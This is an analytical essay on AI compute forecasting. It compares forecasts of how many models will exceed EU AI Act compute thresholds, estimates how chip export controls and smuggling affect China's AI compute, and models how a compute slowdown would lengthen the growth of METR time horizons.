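Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, fitted their method to 296 models released from 2017 to 2023. They left out 2024 because many of that year's smaller models were still missing from the database. The method has five steps:

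1. Project the total compute used for AI. Kumar and Manning blended a historical growth rate with one from Dean's forecast to get a median of 4.1-fold a year, and added random variation.
2. Split this compute between training and other uses. Training of released models gets 40% in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other work.
3. Set the share of training compute that the year's largest run takes. In the hindcast, every share from 5% to 50% was equally likely. For 2025–2028 they kept these limits but made low shares more likely, because they expected more developers to train at the largest scale. This lowers the middle value from 27.5% to about 16%.
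4. Distribute training compute by model size. The fraction that goes to models of size m or smaller is (m / largest run)^k, with k between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute get 90% of the total, the next tenfold size range gets 9%, and so on.
5. Draw models from each size range until its compute runs out, and count those above the threshold.

Across 1,000 repetitions, the median forecast was that 165 models would exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median was 81 models, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. The 10^26 threshold came from the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 US export rule that the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would rescind.

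When k is 1, developers train equally many models in every tenfold size range, and a short formula approximates the whole method:

new models above the threshold per year ≈ ln(largest run / threshold) / largest run's share

For example, the models in the 2023 data used a total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP for training. If that total grows 4.1-fold a year for five years, and is then reduced by a quarter because training's share falls from 40% to 30%, it reaches 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2028. If the largest run takes 15.8% of this, it uses 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP, or about 1,900 times the EU threshold. The natural logarithm of 1,900 is 7.5, and dividing by 0.158 gives 48 new models above the threshold. The table compares the formula with the yearly increase in Kumar and Manning's median.

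| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^25, by the formula | Increase in the published median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 23 | 22 |
| 2026 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 32 | 32 |
| 2027 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 39 | 40 |
| 2028 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 48 | 48 |

Growth in compute affects the result only through a logarithm, so the yearly count of models rises by roughly the same number each year. The total therefore grows faster each year, but not exponentially. The logarithm also limits the effect of an error in the growth rate. Dean's rate was for the leading developer, not for all AI work, so 4.1-fold may be too high. But if growth from 2025 were 3-fold, as Epoch AI estimates for the world's stock of compute in 2025, the formula would still give about 144 models by the end of 2028.

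The largest run's share has a much stronger effect because the formula divides by it. If the share were 50% every year, about 77 models would be above the EU threshold by the end of 2028, compared with about 375 if it were 5%. The historical data for this share have one value per year, such as 46% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 15% for Google's Minerva in 2022. Kumar and Manning discarded the 2018 value of 78% as an outlier.

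### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts with the largest training run instead of the total. It estimates that run's compute by multiplying the cost of the largest training cluster by hardware performance per dollar and by the length of the run. It then forecasts how many notable models developers will release each year and how many of them will be near the frontier, meaning they use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Finally, it draws each model's training compute from the historical distribution, adjusted so that the forecast number of models falls near the frontier.

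The three scenarios differ in these assumptions:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the frontier in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

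Epoch checked how much power all these training runs would need. Its first versions of the median and aggressive scenarios needed more than seemed available in 2030, so it reduced the cost of the largest cluster in both. Even after that cut, the aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts for training alone, but Epoch expected all AI data centers combined to have only around 100. It called this outcome plausible but unlikely.

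The two forecasts are close at first. For the end of 2026, Kumar and Manning's median is 24 models above 10^26 FLOP, with an interval of 12 to 38, compared with Epoch's 30. A year later the medians are 47 and about 80. One reason they diverge is that Epoch's forecast includes 18% annual growth in the number of notable models, while Kumar and Manning's does not. Their early agreement only weakly supports either forecast, since both use the same database.

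### What the observed counts can tell us

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models estimated to have used at least 10^25 FLOP, and it seems not to have published a newer count. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 45 models, with an interval of 32 to 64. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced about two such models a month in 2024. At that pace, the count would have risen from 33 to about 45 by the end of 2025, in line with the forecast.

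The same steady pace would give 117 models by the end of 2028, which is within the forecast interval of 103 to 306. So an outcome within the interval wouldn't confirm the forecast's main claim that releases accelerate.

The count of 33 is uncertain. Epoch labels only nine of the estimates high-precision. Six models have estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so errors of 20% could put them below the threshold. For one of these, Inflection-2.5, the developer's statements imply 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch raised the figure to 10^25 because the model outperformed a predecessor that had used that much. Epoch also names 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but can't rule out. If all of them were above it, the count would be 55.

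When developers disclose too little, Epoch often estimates training compute from a model's benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method doesn't work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute to answer each question. Epoch still included o1, without a numerical estimate, because of its abilities and OpenAI's resources.

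Too little public information exists to judge either forecast for 10^26 FLOP. The mid-2025 list has only two models with estimates above that threshold, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 brings the total to three. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, although Kumar and Manning's central assumptions imply a run about three times as large during 2026. Three known models is far below the 24 to 30 forecast for the end of the year, but the known count is only a minimum because developers disclose so little.

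Late entries are a smaller problem at this scale. Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks of release and finds others in periodic reviews. Missing data affect lower thresholds more. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted 127 models known to exceed 10^23 FLOP and another 94 that probably did but lacked confirmed compute figures.

Both forecasts also count only notable models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. By 2028, the EU threshold may be about as far below the frontier as 10^23 FLOP was in May 2025. If about half of the models above the threshold are notable then too, the median forecast of 165 would correspond to about 340 models in total. Kumar and Manning tried to correct for such gaps by allocating a larger share of compute to smaller models. With k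 between 0.5 and 0.7, their median rose to 359, with an interval of 205 to 637.

However, that correction may be too large. Epoch counts any model that cost more than $1 million to train as notable, and a run of 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of dollars in 2025. At the current rate of hardware improvement, such a run would still cost well over $1 million in 2028, so the model would qualify as notable if someone published enough about it.

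### How much the hindcasts prove

In Kumar and Manning's hindcast for 2020–2023, the 90% intervals contained every observed count. In 2023, for example, 19 models were above 10^24 FLOP, within an interval of 13 to 44, and four were above 10^25, within an interval of 0 to 5. Kumar and Manning called this "considerable evidence" that the intervals for 2025–2028 would also contain the true counts.

The hindcast is only weak evidence about years the forecasters haven't seen, because they fitted the method to the same years they tested it on. They chose the range for the largest run's share after seeing that it had mostly been between 10% and 50%, and they chose the range for k in the same way. Such a hindcast can still show that a method doesn't fit even its own data.

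The method also had few real chances to fail. The hindcast covered three fixed thresholds over four years, or 12 counts. Four of these were zeros that the method predicted exactly, since no model was near the threshold. The other eight overlap because each year's total includes the models from earlier years. Even if the eight were independent, intervals that contain the true count only 80% of the time would contain all eight about one time in six.

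The hindcast also tested a slightly different method from the headline forecast, which gives more probability to low shares for the largest run. With the hindcast's equal probabilities, the forecast's median for 2028 would be 137 instead of 165.

The end of 2024 is a better check because it wasn't in the fitted data. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch's data showed 24. But Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest run to the known estimate for GPT-4o. The formula suggests that the central forecast would have been 14 to 18 if they had drawn that run's share at random.

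Epoch tested its method by holding back later data. Using data up to 2022, it forecast the number of new models in 2024 and was off by five on average across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. These are fairer tests, but in them Epoch extrapolated the trend in training compute directly, without forecasting investment or the other inputs. The results therefore support the way Epoch counts models more than its assumptions about a $200 billion cluster.

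### Tying the threshold to the largest run

A regulator could set the threshold relative to the largest run so far, for example at a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning suggest that the regulator could fix the reference model at the start of each three-month period, so that developers know what the threshold is. They forecast that such a rule would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028.

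This number hardly changes because the largest run is always 10 times a relative threshold, whereas its ratio to a fixed threshold grows every year. The formula therefore gives a yearly count of ln 10 / 0.158, or about 15, and an error in the estimated growth rate of compute doesn't affect the forecast.

The count is uncertain even though its median is steady, because it depends on the largest run's share. The 90% interval for 2028 is 7 to 35. The observed counts for 2020–2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11. The same method gives 31 for 2024, when GPT-4o's share was unusually small.

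A relative threshold also exempts increasingly capable models. Suppose the compute used in the largest training run grows 5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model just below the threshold would then use five times as much compute as one just below it a year earlier, and use it three times as effectively. It would be as capable as a model trained with 15 times the earlier model's compute using the earlier algorithms. Under a fixed threshold, this factor would be only 3. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, which would put the factor for a relative threshold between 9 and about 27.

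Which threshold is better depends on the source of the danger. If a model becomes dangerous once it can help someone make a biological weapon, it stays dangerous after other models overtake it, but a relative threshold would eventually exempt it. If the main concern is new capabilities that nobody yet knows how to manage, the most advanced models deserve the most attention. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice think the AI Act reflects the second concern. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they argue that the Act's definition of systemic risk centers on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

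A relative threshold also requires the regulator to know the size of the largest training run. If developers kept a larger run secret, the threshold would stay too low and cover more models than intended. A single very large run could also exempt every other developer. For instance, a run of 10^28 FLOP would raise the threshold to 10^27 FLOP, twice the compute used to train Grok 4.

### Models above the threshold and models the law covers

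A count of models above 10^25 FLOP can include models that have no extra duties under the AI Act. Of the 33 models on Epoch's list, four came from Chinese developers that may not offer them in the EU, and Meta was still training one, Llama 4 Behemoth. Another three generate video, and Kumar and Manning thought it unclear whether such models count as general-purpose under the Act. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a model trained only for a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, falls outside the rules on general-purpose models however much compute it used.

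A model's release date also affects when the duties apply. They began in August 2025, but Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that models already on the market have a transition period. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that amendments in July 2026 left the duties in place.

Other rules could make the number of models the law covers higher than a count of training runs. Epoch AI counts a model and later versions built on it as one. But under the Commission's guidelines, as Epoch AI describes them, a modified version is a distinct model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. More versions could qualify if developers use more compute for reinforcement learning after the initial training.

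The drafters of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties. That was reasonable in mid-2025, because the 33 models on Epoch's list came from only 12 developers. Arab48 reports that in October 2026 the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, though they may not all have a model above the threshold.

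The Commission can also reduce the number of covered models by raising the threshold or accepting more challenges from providers. The drafters urged the Commission to consider both because they expected hundreds of models to exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although EU governments and experts had asked for one.

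Neither forecast includes developers' possible responses to the rule, such as training slightly smaller models to stay below the threshold. Under the formula, only about four models a year would fall between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If all their developers cut back, the count for 2028 would drop by about 18 out of 165. Most models would be far above the threshold by then, so avoidance near it would have a modest effect.

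Withholding models from the EU could have a larger effect, because developers can withhold a model of any size. This would lower the number of models the law covers without changing how many exist. Developers could also publish less about their training compute. Epoch's count would then fall even if they trained just as many large models, and someone comparing counts before and after the rule could mistake the missing data for an effect of the policy.

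## Estimating what chip export controls change

A forecaster can estimate the effect of an export control by comparing how much compute each route supplies with and without it. A country can import chips legally, make its own, have foreign factories make them through intermediaries, smuggle them in, or rent computing time abroad. If a control targets only legal imports, companies respond by using the other routes more. The numbers in this table are illustrative:

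| Route | No control | Control, no response | Control, with responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Domestic production | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Made abroad through intermediaries | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Smuggling | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Renting abroad | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 130 | 50 | 105 |

If nobody responded to the control, it would cut the total by 80 units. In the last column, the seller has designed a weaker chip that complies with the rules and the other routes have grown, so the total falls by only 25. A forecaster who ignored these responses would overestimate the effect about threefold.

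The forecaster also has to specify the alternative policy. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that with a complete ban on chip exports to China and no smuggling, the US would obtain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026. The estimate fell to less than 4 times if the US allowed sales of the B30A, a weaker Blackwell chip meant for China. The gap between these figures is probably close to the largest effect the decision could have, because some smuggling would continue under a ban and Chinese companies might not buy every chip on offer.

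### China's compute by route

ChinaTalk's supply-based estimate counts China's chips by the route they came through, mostly up to the end of 2025. It came out very close to ChinaTalk's estimate from workloads.

| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
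| Renting abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Chips made abroad through intermediaries have no separate row because Huawei's output already includes them, and listing them again would count them twice. However, counting them as domestic overstates what China can make by itself. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

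The first three routes add up to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide. This is close to Epoch AI's customs-based figure of about 10%, but the agreement only weakly supports either figure because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch. Including rented compute raises China's share to 14%. The 14% figure is the better guide to what Chinese companies can use now, and the 9% figure is the better guide to what China would keep if it lost access to foreign data centers.

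National totals don't show how much compute a country can put in one place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, or about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent. Blackwell chips need about 830 watts per H100-equivalent, so Huawei uses about two and a half times as much power for the same peak speed. This comparison covers only two sites, so it can't replace a national count.

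### What each route would have supplied

Imports of the H20 give some evidence of what China would have imported without controls. While the chip was on sale, Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth, totaling about 220,000 H100-equivalents of computing speed. At 2024 prices of $25,000 to $32,000 each, the same money would have bought 560,000 to 720,000 H100s or H200s. If spending would have been the same without the control, the control reduced the computing speed China gained from these imports by 61% to 69%.

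That range doesn't cover the main uncertainties. Buyers might have spent more if they could have bought better chips, or a worldwide shortage might have left Nvidia with none to sell them. The result also depends on how compute is measured. The H20 has fast memory and, according to ChinaTalk, is arguably better than the H100 at running trained models, so the control may have had little or no effect on buyers' capacity to run them.

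Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of chip smuggling. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents left legal supply chains. Epoch discounts doubtful allegations and scales up the total, assuming that about 25% of diversion comes to light. This gives 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells, which gives 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

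Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged diversion. US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but explicitly claim that only $510 million worth reached China. In the other case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found at its sites, and nobody has established where they went. The assumed detection rate matters even more than these cases. If 10% of diversion were detected instead of 25%, the estimate based on allegations would be 2.5 times as large.

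Other estimates of smuggling broadly agree, but they share methods and evidence. ChinaTalk started from the 2024 figure of about 140,000 chips in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Epoch adapted the CNAS method for its gray market estimate. A single news story can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro case became public.

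There is some evidence that smuggling increases when legal routes close. After the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, the Financial Times found that smugglers had brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips in about three months. Epoch converts this to roughly 44,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H20 sales in the first quarter of 2025 came to about 54,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggling may therefore have replaced much of the lost computing speed, although some of the smuggling would have happened anyway.

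Renting is probably the largest route, and it is the hardest to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent. None of the four main American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for advanced chips fell in China and rose in nearby countries, where companies built data centers to serve Chinese customers.

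In November 2026 the US government moved to close this route. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know a data center will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the limit equals only about 760 H100s. Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

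Early reactions give only a rough idea of the rule's effect. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying that the rule "sets everyone back in China", though Tencent would benefit if the US relaxed it. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that Nvidia could lose $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue the next year. Nvidia expects no loss because other customers are waiting for the chips. If Nvidia is right, the rule will change who gets the chips but not how many are made, and chips that would have gone to China may go to China's American competitors.

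### A forecast that depended on Beijing

The Substrate, an online publication, forecast that China would acquire compute equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. In its forecast, about 60% would come from legally imported H200s, 25% from Huawei's domestic production, and the rest from smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad through intermediaries. The forecast didn't include rented compute.

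For legal imports, the median was 230,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 0 to 300,000. The median is 72% of 320,000, not 60%. The two percentages can both be correct if China imports nothing in some simulated futures, because those futures lower the average share but hardly affect the median.

An interval that starts at zero means the chance of practically no imports was at least 5%, and the median of 230,000 means it was less than 50%. The interval doesn't show where in that range the probability lay, which was the most important thing to know. Imports would probably be large if Beijing approved them and close to zero if it didn't, yet the interval suggests that a result in between, such as 100,000, was likely.

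A probability of approval and a separate forecast for each case would have been clearer. If, for illustration, approval had a 70% chance and would bring in 250,000 B300-equivalents, while refusal would bring in none, the average would be 175,000, which is far from either outcome. A precedent could have helped set the probability. In August 2025, The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reported that about 700,000 H20s were idle because Beijing had told companies to stop buying them.

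Signals about H200 sales to China changed several times during 2026. In January, the US replaced its presumption against exporting the chips with case-by-case review, and China agreed to import several hundred thousand, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By May, the US had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. But Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that Nvidia hadn't delivered any because the companies pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

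In November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Later that month, The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its latest quarter and had then stopped shipping them. At 2024 prices, that revenue corresponds to 75,000 to 96,000 H200s, or 30,000 to 38,000 B300-equivalents if a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s. Some of those chips may be among the 600,000 in Hong Kong.

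Legal H200 imports therefore look likely to end up near the bottom of the forecast interval. By the same conversion, the chips in Hong Kong equal 240,000 B300s, almost exactly the forecast median. The forecast may have been about right on how many chips Nvidia could supply and wrong about how Beijing would respond. A result inside the interval is only weak evidence that the forecast was good, because the interval was wide enough to contain almost any result.

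The forecast for domestic chips, by contrast, seems to have been too low. It implied that Huawei would make the equivalent of about 80,000 B300s, partly because high-bandwidth memory was scarce. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s or about 350,000 B300s, and that half of them would be a new design that doesn't need high-bandwidth memory. If Epoch is right, Huawei alone will supply more peak computing speed than the forecast expected from all routes, although slower memory makes the new chips less useful for some work. Because the two errors have opposite effects on the total, a forecaster who checked only the total could miss both.

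CNA reports that the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. These cards are less powerful and comply with US rules.

China imported few H200s in 2026 because Beijing refused them, even though the US had allowed the sales. The low imports are therefore not a direct effect of US controls, but Beijing might have been less determined to avoid American chips if the US had never restricted them. That is a reason to count the refusal as a response to the controls when estimating the effect of all controls since 2022. The 2026 decision to allow H200 sales, considered alone, made little difference to China's compute because of the refusal.

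### A wider gap or faster substitution

Supporters of export controls, including CNAS, argue that the controls keep China's compute well behind America's. The AI developer Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies, also supports them. The best evidence for this argument is how little Huawei makes compared with Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, projected that Huawei's output of computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

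CFR based its argument for a widening gap between Huawei and Nvidia on what it considered very aggressive assumptions, including that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei did make 800,000. Even so, Epoch puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's output has grown too. The argument therefore still holds, even though the earlier public estimates of Huawei's production were far too low.

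Critics argue that controls give Chinese companies a reason to replace American chips and to use compute more efficiently. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, the rollout of Chinese chips seems to have accelerated as controls tightened, and these chips now run popular models and are beginning to train some. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which Chinese developers use Huawei's chips, find faults in its software and help to fix them. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that this risk contributed to American officials' decision to allow H200 sales.

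Some of the evidence for substitution is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power, at least on paper. But Epoch attributes this to the pause in Nvidia's exports, which would have raised Huawei's share even if Huawei's output had stayed the same. In an interview discussed in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested that China could make up for slower chips by using four or ten times as many. But Nvidia profits from sales to China, and Huawei currently makes only about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia.

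Both sides cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which released models nearly as capable as the best American ones in early 2025 after reporting relatively little training compute. Critics think it found efficient methods because chips were scarce. DeepSeek used H800s, which complied with the first controls and had roughly the same arithmetic speed as H100s, so its success is weak evidence about the stricter rules that followed. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek later tried to train a model on Huawei chips, couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

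More recent claims differ on how much Chinese developers rely on domestic chips. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models, which suggest that developers trained them on Blackwell chips. The US has never allowed Nvidia to sell those chips to China. If so, smuggled or rented chips still matter more for these models than domestic ones. But the Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

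Data from before the controls can't resolve the dispute, so a better test is how many chips China makes using only its own processors and memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output, if it uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Production several times higher would suggest that China is replacing foreign components faster than supporters of controls expect.

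Another test would come if Beijing let in the H200s now in Hong Kong. If Chinese companies then bought fewer Huawei chips, that would suggest the shortage of American chips had been driving demand for domestic ones. If orders stayed the same, the more likely cause would be Beijing's industrial policy, which might have existed without US controls. The test would not work if Beijing made companies buy domestic chips in exchange for import permits, as it was considering in late 2025.

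Algorithms are improving everywhere, so chip scarcity explains China's efficiency gains only if Chinese developers are improving faster than American ones. American companies disclose too little to check this well. Whether having less compute slows the growth of China's AI capabilities is a separate question.

The evidence favors supporters of controls up to about 2028, because Epoch's estimates put Huawei at least 20 times behind Nvidia even at the extremes of their intervals. The 2030s are much less certain, since China is still building the factories that would make substitution possible.

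### Why early evaluations mislead

A control on finished chips can reduce sales within months, as the H20 figures show, but it affects installed capacity more slowly because existing chips keep running. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and would add 100 a year, and a control halves the additions. After one year the country has 150 units instead of 200, or 25% less. After three years it has 250 instead of 400, or 38% less.

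Stockpiling also distorts estimates of a ban's effect. If buyers who normally import 100 units a quarter import 200 just before a ban and none in the next quarter, comparing the two quarters shows a drop of 200, twice the ban's actual effect on imports. Measuring installed capacity instead would show no effect for a quarter, because the extra 100 units replace the missing imports.

Controls on components can take about two years to have much effect. Before the US restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million memory stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei's output nearly doubles from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, but this doesn't show that the control failed. About 510,000 of the 2026 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, and only 240,000 use Chinese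 high-bandwidth memory.

Controls on chip-making equipment work even more slowly, because factories keep the machines they already have. The US and its allies restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China, and Epoch expects Chinese alternatives to arrive only after 2030. Until then, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, can make chips with only about half the transistor density of TSMC's. The disadvantage grows when Nvidia starts stacking processor layers, which Epoch expects in 2028, two years before Huawei does. An evaluation covering only the first two or three years of equipment controls would miss most of these effects.

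China's response to the controls also takes time. Under optimistic assumptions about memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, compared with about 1 million using Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2028. The estimated effect of the controls could therefore be small in 2026, large in 2028 and smaller again in 2030. A forecaster should estimate the effect separately for each date and record when stockpiles are likely to run out and when new factories are likely to open.

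Prices respond sooner than quantities. CNA reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October 2026, three times as much as a year earlier. The increase is good evidence of a shortage, but US controls, Beijing's import limits and rising demand for AI all contributed, and we can't tell from the price alone how much each one did.

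## Estimating how far less compute would slow AI progress

How much a cap or shortage of compute would slow AI progress depends largely on whether finding better algorithms also requires more compute. At the yearly rates used earlier, 5-fold for training compute and 3-fold for algorithms, the combined effect is the same as increasing training compute 15-fold a year. If training compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the combined growth would be 3-fold a year, or 41% of the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. But if researchers need ever more compute to find better algorithms, and the cap limits their experiments too, combined growth would eventually fall toward zero.

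### From compute growth to longer tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, developed the measure and usually reports it for a 50% chance of success. METR (2026) cautions that a model with a 50% time horizon of several hours can't take over every shorter task, because some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

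From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research and development compute also grew at a roughly steady rate. Whitfill and colleagues connect the two trends in four steps:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, A. If this relationship is a power law, the horizon is proportional to (A × C)^γ. They estimate that γ is about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long.
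2. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rates add up: growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).
3. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use compute E, but improvements may become harder to find. The yearly change in A is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, so its growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate is steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means that growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.
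4. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of compute, C and E grow at the same rate, and growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

Everything in the last formula except the growth of compute is constant, so halving that growth also halves the growth of the time horizon. If compute growth fell from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, for example, the horizon would take twice as long to double.

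The formulas also apply to a cap that limits training runs but not experiments. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With that value, if C stopped growing while E kept growing at its old rate, the time horizon would grow 51% more slowly.

One projection uses OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. OpenAI expects compute to grow at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Under this projection, AI can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests.

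The delay is longer for the 80% horizon because it is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose the growth rate halves when a milestone is still three seven-month doublings away. Those doublings then take 42 months instead of 21, a delay of 21 months. If six doublings remain, the delay is 42 months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested how much the result depends on their simplifications. If human researchers also contribute to algorithms and their number keeps growing, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The shape of the relationship between compute and horizon matters more. When they let γ fall as compute grows, which fitted their data slightly better, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

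### What the past data can test

To check the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in one family use the same algorithms, so if the power law holds, log horizon should rise in a straight line with log training compute, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores and didn't consider the test decisive.

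This test supports only the first step of the argument. The third step, that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, matters most for a cap. Whitfill and colleagues assumed it because it was plausible and simplified the model. The steady trends from 2019 to 2025 can't confirm it, because both would also have been steady if algorithms had improved at a constant rate for some other reason, such as better training data.

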